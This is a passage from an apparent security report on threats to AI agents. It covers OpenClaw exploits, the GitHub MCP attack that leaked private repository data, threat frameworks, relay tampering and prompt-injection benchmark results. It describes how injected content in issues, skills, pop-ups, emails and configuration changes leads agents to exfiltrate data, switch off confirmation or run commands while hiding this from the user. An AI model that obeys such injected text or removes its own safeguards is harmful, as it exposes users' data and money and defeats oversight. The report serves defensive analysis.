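- On 25 January, a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces that anyone could reach over the internet. The researcher could read login details for connected applications from the configuration file, and could gain full control of the agent's container (the isolated environment it runs in) by sending it prompts.
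- On 26 January, researchers demonstrated an attack through ClawdHub, a registry where people share OpenClaw skills. Their skill contained a hidden prompt that allowed it to run any code on the user's computer.
- On 1 February, a researcher reported a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer after one click on a malicious link. The attack could change OpenClaw's configuration to turn off user confirmation, and then run commands outside the sandbox.
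- On 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could get the agent to run a script that added lasting instructions to its future system prompts. The attacker could then send new commands from a remote server.

These cases came from researchers, so they show what was possible, not how often criminals did it. MITRE reports that the malicious skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, and connects this to flaws in an API that created a false sense of trust. The download count shows that an attacker can make a skill look popular, but not how many people ran it.

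The investigation repeatedly found the same techniques: direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Changing the configuration is especially useful to an attacker because it can remove a safeguard before the harmful action begins. ATLAS includes this technique, but MITRE lists its mitigations as "still under investigation", along with those for malicious links and for escaping the sandbox.

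ATLAS is also broader than the kill chain. Brodt and colleagues restrict promptware to attacks that exploit the language model. The one-click attack began with a web request that OpenClaw should have rejected, so a company that modelled only prompt injection would miss it. The HiddenLayer attack fits both structures and would probably count as command and control in the kill chain.

### One attack in five structures

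*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes an attack on agents connected to GitHub, a website where programmers store code in public or private repositories. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers set up an account with both kinds of repository and connected it to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's official MCP server. They then posted a malicious issue on the public repository.

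When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the malicious one and followed its instructions. The agent copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the user's salary and their plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose to always allow them.

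heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the attack didn't rely on a bug in the server. The agent could read the private repositories because the server worked through the user's account. Invariant Labs used demonstration repositories and gave no success rate, and the model is now old, so the case is better evidence of how such an attack works than of how often it would succeed today.

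| Structure | Where the attack falls | What a defender would do |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' framework | Data supply chain, within the session, then invocation of a genuine tool | Treat issues as untrusted and give the agent access to fewer repositories |
| Promptware kill chain | Initial access, then actions on objective, perhaps with other stages between them | Find a step after the agent reads the issue at which to stop the attack |
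| AI Agent Traps | Behavioural control, as a "data exfiltration trap" | Test whether text the agent reads can get it to send private data out |
| OWASP Top 10 | ASI04 according to OWASP, though ASI01 and ASI02 fit better | Vet the server under ASI04, or restrict what the agent may do under ASI01 and ASI02 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then exfiltration through an agent's tool | Require human approval and restrict tool calls that depend on untrusted data |

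OWASP's placement is the most likely to mislead. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the exploit under ASI04 to show how easily attackers can poison runtime components, but Invariant Labs stresses that the attack works even when all the tools are trustworthy. The issue could count as a compromised data source under Zealynx's broad description of ASI04. But a security team that sees "supply chain" will probably examine the MCP server's publisher and code, and find nothing wrong with either. The same announcement puts EchoLeak under ASI01, even though it was a very similar attack in which a malicious email got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data.

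Jiang and colleagues' framework is more helpful here because it separates the entry point from the action. The malicious text entered as data, and the harm came from a genuine tool with more access than the task needed. Invariant Labs says GitHub couldn't fix this by changing the server's code, so the defender has to change what the agent may do after reading an issue.

The kill chain leads to a similar conclusion, but it is hard to say how many stages the attack covered. Privilege escalation applies only if the model would normally have refused to copy private information into a public pull request. Persistence is also debatable. The issue stays online for the next agent to find, but Brodt and colleagues count a GitHub issue as persistent in an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser and not in one on GitHub Copilot. The exploit may have covered as few as two stages and still exposed someone's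 salary, so the number of stages is a poor measure of severity.

One rule that Invariant Labs proposes, and sells software to enforce, limits the agent to one repository per session. The agent could still read the malicious issue, but it couldn't then open the private repositories. It also couldn't do legitimate work that spans several repositories. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison describes the case more generally, as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The theft needed all three, so removing any one would have prevented it.

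### Choosing a structure

Jiang and colleagues' framework is the best starting point for an inventory, since the clerk's company can use it to list what her agent reads and installs and who supplies each item. The company would need something more to decide which of those items to deal with first.

Investigators reconstructing an incident need a sequence of events. If a payment went to the wrong account, they could use the kill chain to ask when the false detail entered the agent's context, whether the agent saved it and whether it reached the purchasing department's agent. They should be willing to leave stages blank, or they may waste time looking for a jailbreak that never happened. ATLAS is better for recording their findings because its techniques are more specific and include ordinary software flaws, but a list of techniques doesn't explain why the agent had access to the payment system.

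The trap classes are useful for a test plan because they cover attacks on the agent's memory and on the person who approves its work, as well as hidden text. But a trap is content that an agent reads, so testers who used only these classes could miss malicious software. They would also need tests for altered scripts and packages, which the tool side of Jiang and colleagues' framework covers.

The OWASP list suits a management report because it is short and a company can make someone responsible for each category. But its order shouldn't set the company's priorities. Auth0 describes the list as running from most to least critical, but a small manufacturer could lose more to a false supplier note, which falls under ASI06, than to any of the five categories above it. Managers also need to see the attack route behind each category, or they may pay for a scan of the MCP server when the problem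 is the agent's access.

The company can keep one inventory instead of five separate threat models, and label each item with an OWASP category and any ATLAS techniques that apply. The forged account number should have its own entry whichever structure the company uses, because none of the five has a clear place for a false fact in a document the agent is supposed to read.

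## Listing what an agent reads and who can change it

To list what the clerk's agent depends on, someone can follow one week's payments from her first request to the finished batch and write down everything the agent reads, loads or calls. The list should also cover anything that affects the harness, since a settings file can remove an approval step without ever entering the model's context. Each item then needs five entries:

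- **Who can write to it:** everyone who is able to change the content, whether or not they are supposed to.
- **When it loads:** at the start of every session, or only when a task calls for it.
- **How long it persists:** for one session, or until someone deletes it.
- **Whether the user sees it:** a file that the clerk could open but never does counts as unseen.
- **What it can change:** information, instructions, the available tools or permissions.

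The last entry is more useful if it records only what an item can change when everything works as intended. An invoice, for example, supplies information, while a skill supplies instructions and scripts. A model may follow commands in any text it reads, so a column that included unintended effects would list almost every item as able to change the agent's instructions.

Instructions are also easy to mistake for permissions. In Barclay's example, a file tells an agent to check with the user before running destructive commands. The user then asks the agent to delete a database table, reset some code and remove a folder. Over three runs of the same request, the agent checks before one of these actions, then before two, then before none. Such a file belongs under instructions, because permissions include only limits that the harness enforces.

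### Files on the laptop

Many of the items are files that the user has never opened. Barclay's article for Origin lists 28 places on a Mac where agents store data such as configuration, memory, transcripts and skills. Most of the files are plain text or simple structured formats such as JSON and Markdown, though some agents use a small database. Barclay found only one product, ChatGPT Desktop for macOS, that protected this data on disk in any way. Any program running under the user's account, including a malicious package installed for an unrelated purpose, can probably edit the other products' files.

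The list is a useful guide to where to look, although Barclay says it is incomplete and Origin has a commercial interest in the problem. One entry is a file where Claude Code stores account details and information about each project. Claude Code writes to it at the start and end of every session, so a recent change does not indicate tampering.

Barclay also compares two laptops on which the same user, in the same project, asks an agent to chart last quarter's revenue. Both have an instruction file and session memory. The first also has a finance skill and an MCP server for a database, and its agent finishes with one network call and writes no files. The second has neither, but has notes from an earlier quarter. Its agent makes about 12 network calls, writes three files and starts another program. Barclay offers this as an illustration and reports no repeated trials, but the effect follows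 from how a harness assembles its context. The clerk's company therefore can't reuse her inventory for a colleague in purchasing without checking what is on the colleague's laptop, even if both have the same agent.

### Sources beyond the laptop

The clerk's mailbox and her suppliers' websites are obvious remote sources. Shared documents are easier to misjudge, because everyone who can edit one, possibly including people outside the company, can write to the agent's input. An MCP server's operator writes its tool descriptions, but its results may contain text from anyone who can put data into the system behind it. In the GitHub attack, a genuine server delivered an issue that a stranger had posted.

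Some companies also reach the model through a relay, a service that resells access to models from several providers, often at a lower price. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, explain that a relay decrypts each request before forwarding it over a second connection, so its operator can read and change traffic in both directions. The operator can return a tool call that the model never made, without having to trick the model. A strict reading of the Man-in-the-Environment definition would leave relays out of the inventory, because that adversary does not change the system prompt and a relay can.

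*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. One paid and eight free relays injected malicious code, and 17 accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. Wu and colleagues later tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. Four of these relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, but none did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later.

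The two studies looked at different markets. Liu and colleagues bought access to relays through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through Shopify storefronts, and collected free relays from public communities. Wu and colleagues studied only relays that had an English interface and accepted cards or PayPal. They sent single, harmless requests, which they warn may not trigger attacks that depend on credentials or longer conversations. Two of the relays Liu and colleagues tested attacked only under certain conditions, so a company that tests its relay and finds nothing wrong still knows fairly little about what the relay could do later.

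### The clerk's inventory

Suppose the clerk's company buys model access through a relay to save money. Her inventory might begin like this, where "local programs" means any software running under her account.

| Item | Who can write to it | When it loads | How long it persists | Does she see it? | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices in email | Anyone who can email her | When the agent opens one | Until someone deletes the email | Usually, but not hidden text | Information |
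| Pages found by web search | Anyone who can publish a page | When the agent opens a result | One session, unless the agent saves it | Rarely | Information |
| Supplier websites | The supplier, its web host, anyone who breaks in | When the agent checks details | One session, unless the agent saves it | Sometimes | Information |
| Payments spreadsheet | The clerk, purchasing staff, both departments' agents | When the agent updates it | Indefinitely | Yes | Information |
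| Supplier notes | The agent, local programs | When they seem relevant | Until someone deletes them | Rarely | Information |
| Standing instructions | The clerk, IT staff, local programs | Every session | Until someone edits them | Rarely | Instructions |
| Settings file | IT staff, local programs | When the agent starts | Until someone edits it | Rarely | Tools, permissions |
| Spreadsheet skill | Its publisher, local programs | When a task needs it | Until an update or removal | Only its name | Instructions, tools |
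| Accounting MCP server | Its operator, staff who enter accounts data | Descriptions every session, results on each call | While connected | Rarely | Information, tools |
| Relay | Its operator | Every step | While the company uses it | No | Information, instructions, tools |

The second column shows only those who can write to each item directly. The agent writes the supplier notes itself, but it bases them on invoices, so anyone who can email the clerk may be able to influence the notes. The same is true of the spreadsheet if the agent copies remarks into it. Wherever the agent is listed as a writer, the reviewer should also list everyone who can write to the things the agent reads. This step is easy to skip because the notes look like an internal record.

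### Ranking the rows

A security team that ordered its review by file type would probably start with the MCP server and the skill's scripts, because they contain code. It would check the settings file next and leave notes and documents until last. It might miss the relay and the web pages, since they aren't files on the laptop.

The reviewer can instead group the items in the inventory by who can write to them, including through the agent, and sort each group by how powerful the items' effects are, with permissions first, then tools, instructions and information. Where two items have the same effect, the one that lasts longer or that the clerk is less likely to see goes higher.

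| Who can write, directly or through the agent | Items in order | Place in a list sorted by file type |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone outside the company | Supplier notes, payments spreadsheet, invoices, pages found by search | Near the bottom, with search pages missing |
| A particular outside party | Relay, spreadsheet skill, MCP server, supplier websites | Skill and server at the top, relay and websites missing |
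| Only staff and local programs | Settings file, standing instructions | In the middle |

Plain-text notes about a supplier now rank above a program that connects to the company's accounts. That makes sense for this agent because a stranger may be able to alter the notes with one email, and a false account number in them could affect payments for months.

The order depends on correctly identifying who can change each item. If the agent can edit its own settings file, strangers may be able to change that file through the agent, and the file moves from the last group to the top of the first. Several of the OpenClaw attacks that MITRE investigated involved changes to the agent's configuration, so this is worth checking before anything else. The ranking also measures exposure, not the size of a loss. A company using a free relay from an unknown operator might reasonably deal with the relay first,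 because the operator could alter every payment.

### Sources that only appear during the task

No such inventory can be complete, because an agent may find new sources and choose new tools during the task, as in the travel example from Jiang and colleagues. Similarly, Barclay says that a company can list the types of files an agent might read on a laptop, but can't predict which of them a given laptop will have or what they will contain.

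The inventory can list open-ended sources as classes, as it does in the row for web search. Each class needs a rule for what belongs to it and a description of who can add to it and how the agent picks from it. "Pages found by web search" meets this standard, since anyone can publish a page, and the search engine and the model together determine which pages the agent reads. "The internet" is too broad because it would put a supplier's own website in the same row as a stranger's blog.

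A class should be split if different people can write to different parts of it. Email from addresses the company has on file could have its own row, for example, although a fraudster who takes over a supplier's account could then write to the more trusted row. An item should also move to another class if it is kept after the task ends. If the agent saves a phone number from a search result in the supplier notes, the number should be classed with those notes because it will last as long as they do.

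The list also needs a class for newly chosen tools, such as "software the agent decides to install". Its entry should state the most that such software could do under the clerk's login. Her work shouldn't require the agent to install anything, so the company can record that it expects this class to stay empty. Any program that appears there is then worth investigating.

### Component lists for agents

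Several groups are trying to extend the software bill of materials to AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for AI systems in seven categories, covering models, datasets, infrastructure and security controls, among other things. The elements can cover the tools a system uses and the outside services it contacts, including web searches, but none is dedicated to an agent's memory or instruction files. The working group considered, but did not add, a separate element for how much a system can decide by itself, partly because countries may handle the matter differently.

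Researchers have proposed lists that fit agents more closely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) outlines an Agent Bill of Materials that records the model, the tools and their permissions, and a hash of the system prompt. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. A hash of the agent's initial memory is optional, but for the clerk's agent it would be out of date as soon as the agent saved its first note. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* describes a narrower list that records each installed skill's hash, dependencies, known flaws and declared permissions. Neither list includes documents the agent reads, such as invoices.

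Other proposals focus on what the agent is allowed to do. The list that *AgentFlow* helps produce should show which agents can call which tools, how memory passes information along and which safeguards protect important actions. Producing it requires source code, which a company that buys a closed product won't have. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) lists an agent's autonomy, tool permissions, memory, credentials, approval steps and logs. Dutta and Moharir filled in the list for 13 open-source agents. By their count, it covers 14 of 16 aspects of an agent, against one for an ordinary software list, though they chose the 16 aspects themselves. They then made 33 changes to the completed lists, such as removing an approval step, and their software identified the type of every change. The software is useful for reviewing updates, but it compares what people have declared, so it would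 miss a change that nobody recorded.

A list made while the agent works could include the invoices and web pages themselves. *Agentic AI and the Software Supply Chain*, a blog post by Mohannad Alhanahnah, proposes a "Context Bill of Materials" for dependencies that an agent loads as it runs, but doesn't present a working version. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) includes an OpenClaw plugin that links the agent's capabilities to a record of what it did, including what it read from and wrote to memory. An investigator could use such a record to trace a false supplier note back to its source. Commercial tools may eventually share a format for such records. CycloneDX, a widely used standard for bills of materials, is due to cover an agent's permitted and observed behaviour in version 2.0, which its developers expect to release in autumn 2026.

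These proposals cover who can write to each source in much less detail. Dutta and Moharir come closest, by labeling where retrieved documents come from and which inputs the agent should trust. But a reviewer who saw the clerk's mailbox labeled as an approved source wouldn't learn from the label that any stranger can put an invoice in it. The company can take the entries for its software from one of these lists, but it will have to fill in the writers column itself.

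## Attacks through web pages, messages and screens

An attacker who can't access a user's computer can still email the user an invoice, run a website that the user's agent opens or post a comment on a page it reads. Researchers report success rates from under 1% to 100% for redirecting agents with such content. Some of that range comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from how much the researchers let the attacker know, how many tries they allowed and what they counted as a success.

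### Where an outsider can put the content

Harnesses show web pages to models in different forms. Some pass on the HTML, the code behind the page, which can include comments and metadata that a browser never displays. Others use the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, fields and labels, which browsers produce for screen readers. An agent that works through the screen gets a screenshot. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injected text, notes that converting a page from one form to another may remove or alter an injection. For example, a screenshot leaves out an instruction in an HTML comment but includes words inside a picture, which the HTML may not contain. The clerk's company can't tell which hiding places matter until it knows which form her agent reads.

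Attackers don't always need to hide their instructions. If a clerk has given the agent a task and gone to a meeting, an instruction in plain view on the screen works as well as a hidden one.

Attackers can also use the image itself. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, trained small image patches and placed them on web pages they controlled, including a copy of the programming site CSDN. They tested whether the patches led agents using five open or publicly available models to run a command on the computer. In some successful attacks, the agent ran the malicious command and then went back to the user's task, so the clerk could get a correctly updated spreadsheet from an agent that had also run an attacker's command. The tests covered open agents, so they don't show that the same patches would work on a closed commercial product.

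### Steering an agent without a command

Most research on injection concerns text that gives the agent instructions. Content can also change an agent's choice by making one option look better or another harder to reach. This would mostly fall under semantic manipulation in the *AI Agent Traps* classes. The best evidence comes from dark patterns, which are interface designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for paid insurance.

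*DECEPTICON* (2025) tested web agents on pages with dark patterns and found all of them highly susceptible. In control tests without the patterns, leading agents completed more than 99% of the tasks and never ended up with the outcome the pattern promotes, so the patterns caused the failures, not the difficulty of the tasks. Obstruction, which makes the choice the user wants harder to carry out, was the most effective type. It worked 97% of the time on average against agents that receive screenshots with numbered labels on the clickable items, and 89% of the time against the standalone agents.

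People also fall for dark patterns, so a company deciding whether to give a task to an agent needs to know how the agent compares with its staff. *SusBench* (2025) allows such a comparison by adding realistic dark patterns to live websites while an agent or a person uses them. Its 313 tasks span 55 websites and nine common types of dark pattern. *SusBench* tested five computer-use agents and human users, and found that agents can differ in which patterns they fall for.

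A dark pattern on a supplier's website might lead the clerk's agent to accept an express-payment fee. The loss would usually be small, but software that looks for injected instructions would find none on the page.

### The pop-up study

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024, presented at ACL 2025), Zhang, Yu and Yang placed pop-ups in front of agents and reported an average attack success rate of 86%. They used 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, which simulates a desktop, and 72 from VisualWebArena, which contains copies of websites. They tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that are now old.

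Zhang and colleagues' 86% figure measures steps, not tasks: it is the share of steps with a pop-up on the screen at which the agent clicked it. The harness ignored these clicks, so a pop-up could return at the next step and the agent could click it again. The clicks themselves had no harmful effect, but the distraction made the agents fail many more tasks.

The attacker in the main test also knew what the user had asked for and included a short summary of the request in the pop-up. When the researchers had a model guess the request from the screen instead, the attack succeeded much less often. GPT-4 Turbo's click rate on desktop screenshots fell from 93.3% of steps to 53.9%, and GPT-4o's on the websites fell from 62.1% to 8.0%. An advertiser who shows everyone the same pop-up would be much less successful than the attacker who reached 86%.

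### Starting to comply and reaching the attacker's goal

Clicking a pop-up is only the first step of a real attack. To steal a file, an agent may have to find it, copy it, open another site and upload it there. Later benchmarks therefore measure both how often the agent starts following the attacker's instructions and how often the attack succeeds.

In *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), agents began to follow the attacker in 16% to 86% of tests, depending on the model and setup, but reached the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. The tests used copies of GitLab, a site for sharing code, and of the forum Reddit. The attacker could post issues and comments, as in the GitHub attack, but couldn't change the rest of the page. The 21 attacker goals included deleting a project and adding the attacker to a project as an owner. Combining these goals with two user tasks per site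 and two ways of writing the injection gave 84 tests.

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". The agents often got lost, clicked something irrelevant or drifted back to the user's task. OpenAI's o1, which was better at working through pages, had the highest rates on both measures. As in the pop-up study, the attacker's knowledge mattered. When the injected text left out the user's task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 began to comply in 32% of tests instead of 50%, and no longer reached the attacker's goal in any of them.

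A low score on WASP is weaker evidence for a current model than it was for earlier models. *ceLLMate* (2025) points out that the benchmark's fixed attacks are too weak to challenge newer models. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent could finish one of the user tasks, posting a comment on an issue, without reading the description that contained the injection. The researchers therefore changed the task so that the right comment depended on the description.

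*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks that start on a website and do damage on the user's computer. The researchers combined 9 ordinary tasks, such as installing software, with 24 attacker goals and four variations of wording, for 864 tests. The attacker could write only where a normal user could, in forum comments, chat messages and shared files. In the main experiment, the researchers started the agent on the page containing the injection, so that it couldn't avoid the attack by failing to reach the page. They ran each test three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

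The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to carry out the attacker's goal in 64% of tests and succeeded in 43%. File theft accounted for much of the gap between attempts and successes. On the forum and the file-sharing site, the model tried to steal files in about half the tests but never succeeded. In the chat program, where sending things to people is normal, it succeeded in 27%.

Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, asks the user to approve important actions and stops when it detects a possible injection. With both checks on, the attacks succeeded in 7.6% of tests, compared with 30.9% when the researchers simulated a user who lets everything through. The lower figure assumes that the user refuses every time Operator asks for approval during the harmful action, which may be optimistic for a clerk with many invoices to approve.

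Email is the clerk's main exposure, and *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested it directly. The researchers built working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email program, and put visible malicious instructions in them across 306 test cases. The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the user or how the agent worked. In email, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed the attacker's task almost every time it tried, attempting it in 38.5% of cases and completing it in 37.2%. On Amazon, the figures were 47.8% and 31.7%. Whether the malicious message came early or late made little difference overall, though Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable to early messages and Sonnet 3.5 to late ones.

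Cao and colleagues also found that the risk depends on what the user requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when the user asked only for a summary. A malicious request to send something is more plausible when the agent's task already involves sending things. So the clerk's agent is probably more exposed while it prepares payments than it would be if she asked it to list the invoices due.

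| Test and agent | Safeguards | How runs counted | Began to comply | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP, o1 (highest result) | Training to rank instructions | One result per test | 86% | 17% |
| RedTeamCUA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's built-in defences | Any success in three runs | 64% | 43% |
| RedTeamCUA, Operator | Approval and injection checks on | Any success in three runs | 14% | 8% |
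| RedTeamCUA, Operator | User approves everything | Any success in three runs | 48% | 31% |
| VPI-Bench email, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic's built-in defences | Average of three runs | 38.5% | 37.2% |

According to *OSGuard* (2026), a fourth benchmark from 2025, OS-Harm, tests deliberate misuse by the user and harmful behaviour by the model itself, as well as prompt injection, in an environment like OSWorld. Liao and colleagues criticise it for using a language model to judge the results, because an injection that fools the agent could also fool the judge. They instead checked the state of the computer to decide whether an attack had reached its goal.

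### What happened as agents improved

If weak agents are partly protected by their own mistakes, better agents should be easier to exploit unless their resistance also improves. Liao and colleagues later tested this on newer models, using 50 tests that had produced the highest success rates. The agents had to start from the beginning of the task and find the page with the injection themselves.

These attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50% of the time, and in 15 of the 50 tests the model never reached the right page. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reach it only twice, and the attacks succeeded in 38 of its 46 completed tests, or 83%. Claude Opus 4.6 always reached the page. It recognised the injection and refused to follow it in 25 tests, but the attack succeeded in the other 25, with none of the accidents that had protected earlier models. These rates are high because of how the researchers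 chose the tests, so they are better evidence of how the models changed than of how often a typical attack would work.

Tests published in 2026 cover more recent models and show large differences between them. *LivePI* (2026) reports attack success rates from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.3-Codex at 27.2%. These averages combine sources with very different rates. No attack through local documents worked on Opus 4.6, but two of the four that used links to code repositories did. Half the attacks through local documents worked on GLM-5. A company could therefore choose a model with a low average rate and still be exposed through the source its agent reads most.

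*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes tests on legal work that are closer to the clerk's problem. Attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6, each running in its own developer's harness. Moving both models to OpenClaw changed these figures by only a few percentage points. One of the most effective attacks changed the recipient of a confidential email and succeeded in up to 88.2% of cases. Changing the payee on an invoice is a similar attack. OSS-120B, an open model, was compromised less often than the GPT models because it often missed the injected content.

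The newest models seem to resist crude attacks much better than subtle ones. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared injections that have a fixed goal with "near-target" injections, which aim for a result close to what the user wanted. The table gives its results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-calling agents. These results include only cases in which the agent reached the injected text.

| Model | Fixed goal, one try | Fixed goal, three tries | Near-target wrong result, one try | Near-target wrong result, three tries |
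|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.5% |

A payment of the right amount to the wrong account is a near-target result. Someone who tested the clerk's agent only with unrelated instructions, such as deleting files, could conclude that it was almost immune. Near-target attacks that aimed for a harmful result succeeded less often than those that aimed for an incorrect one, and their success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol reached 5.7% in three tries. These agents called tools instead of working through a screen, so the exact rates may not apply to computer-use agents.

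Some attacks do damage even when they fail to achieve their goal. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, found that attacks compromised 8.4% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, well below the average of 19.6%. But Haiku completed 52.6% of the user's tasks under attack, down from 75.0% without attacks. For the clerk, that could mean late payments. The measured compromise rate also depends on the judge. A language model classed 19.6% of runs as compromised, while fixed rules classed 15.4% as compromised.

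The highest recent attack success rates come from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, which has 300 tasks in which the user's instruction is harmless and the danger lies in the environment. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the computer-use agents tested. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rate was 73.0% when it worked alone and 92.7% when it worked in a group of agents. The study suggests that current defences rarely activate again once an agent has started a task.

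### The public competition and Anthropic's own figure

In all these benchmarks, researchers wrote the attacks or had software generate them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead reports on a competition in which members of the public attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The 464 participants made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets, co-wrote the paper.

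An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In one scenario, a fake marketing email got the agent to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so a clerk who read only the agent's report would not notice.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the eight scenarios where agents worked through the screen, the average across models was 3.13%. Both of these models did worse in those scenarios, with rates of 1.1% for Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

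These rates are lower than those of the benchmarks partly because the competition counted every attempt, including drafts that participants never submitted for judging. If it had counted only the 67,634 submissions, the overall rate would have been about 13% instead of 3%. Although 99.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 failed, participants tried often enough to find at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in every scenario.

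The participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could watch how the agent responded before trying again. A fraudster would lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning off, which may have made them easier to fool. In a later test, one model, Kimi K2, resisted more attacks with reasoning on.

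A fraudster could make up for some of this by practising on one model and attacking another. The researchers replayed successful attacks on every model. Those that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but those that succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Participants also found one template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

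According to *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from a double-digit percentage to about 1% with Claude Opus 4.5. That summary doesn't give the number of attempts per attack or the safeguards in use, which a buyer would need to compare the figure with another company's.

Claude Opus 4.5 therefore has published attack success rates of about 1%, 0.5% and 83%, which can all be right because they come from different tests. The 1% is from Anthropic's test of its own browser agent. The 0.5% is the share of successes among all the drafts that hundreds of people tried in the competition. The 83% is from Liao and colleagues, who picked 50 attacks that had already worked well on other agents and gave the model access to a whole computer. None of these tests matches the clerk's situation,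 but the 83% is a reason not to read 0.5% as the chance that a well-prepared attack will succeed.

### Injected text on the public web

Researchers have also started looking for attacks outside tests. Google searched the public web for known patterns of indirect prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, it took snapshots from Common Crawl, an archive of billions of pages, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms.

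Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that it mostly found individual website authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Some pages tried to make a visitor's AI assistant delete all the files on the computer, but Google thought these simple injections were unlikely to succeed. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the malicious category of injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common such injections are.

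Security vendors report somewhat more worrying findings from their own data. According to Help Net Security, Forcepoint, like Google, found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but it saw the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported the first case it had observed of injected text being used to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* says that Unit 42 documented 22 techniques for building such text. Both companies sell security products, and the number of techniques is weak evidence of how many victims there were.

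The advertising case is more informative than the pranks because someone stood to gain from it. The attacker could expect an AI system to read the advertisement and knew roughly what decision the system would make. A fraudster who emails an invoice to a finance department is in a similar position.

### Why crude attacks and high test results can both be real

Benchmarks measure how often an attack works once a capable attacker has put it in front of an agent, whereas web scans count recognisable attacks on public pages. If nobody has yet written good attacks for the open web, benchmark success rates can be high while scans find mostly pranks.

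The people behind the pages also know much less than the attackers in the tests. In the pop-up study and WASP, attackers who didn't know what the user had asked for did far worse. *BrowseSafe++* points out that attacks on real websites may differ from those in existing benchmarks, so a benchmark score may not predict how an agent will perform in real use.

Google's method was also limited to known patterns on archived public pages, so it would miss new wording and anything in a private mailbox, such as EchoLeak, the 2025 email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It would also miss a forged account number in an invoice. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), by a member of Google's security team, warns that injections in the data an assistant uses may work without any direct input from the user.

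The web measurements are therefore most informative about the pages her agent finds through search, where an attacker has to write for an unknown visitor. They provide very little information about her inbox, because a fraudster who writes to her already knows the most useful fact about the task, which is that the company pays invoices.

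## Attacks through tools, skills and software packages

A fraudster who emails an invoice depends on the model reacting to it as intended. A skill or program on the clerk's laptop gives the fraudster a more direct route, because it arrives with her approval and works with her permissions. But the clerk or her agent must first choose it, in the phase that Jiang and colleagues call discovery.

### Package names that models invent

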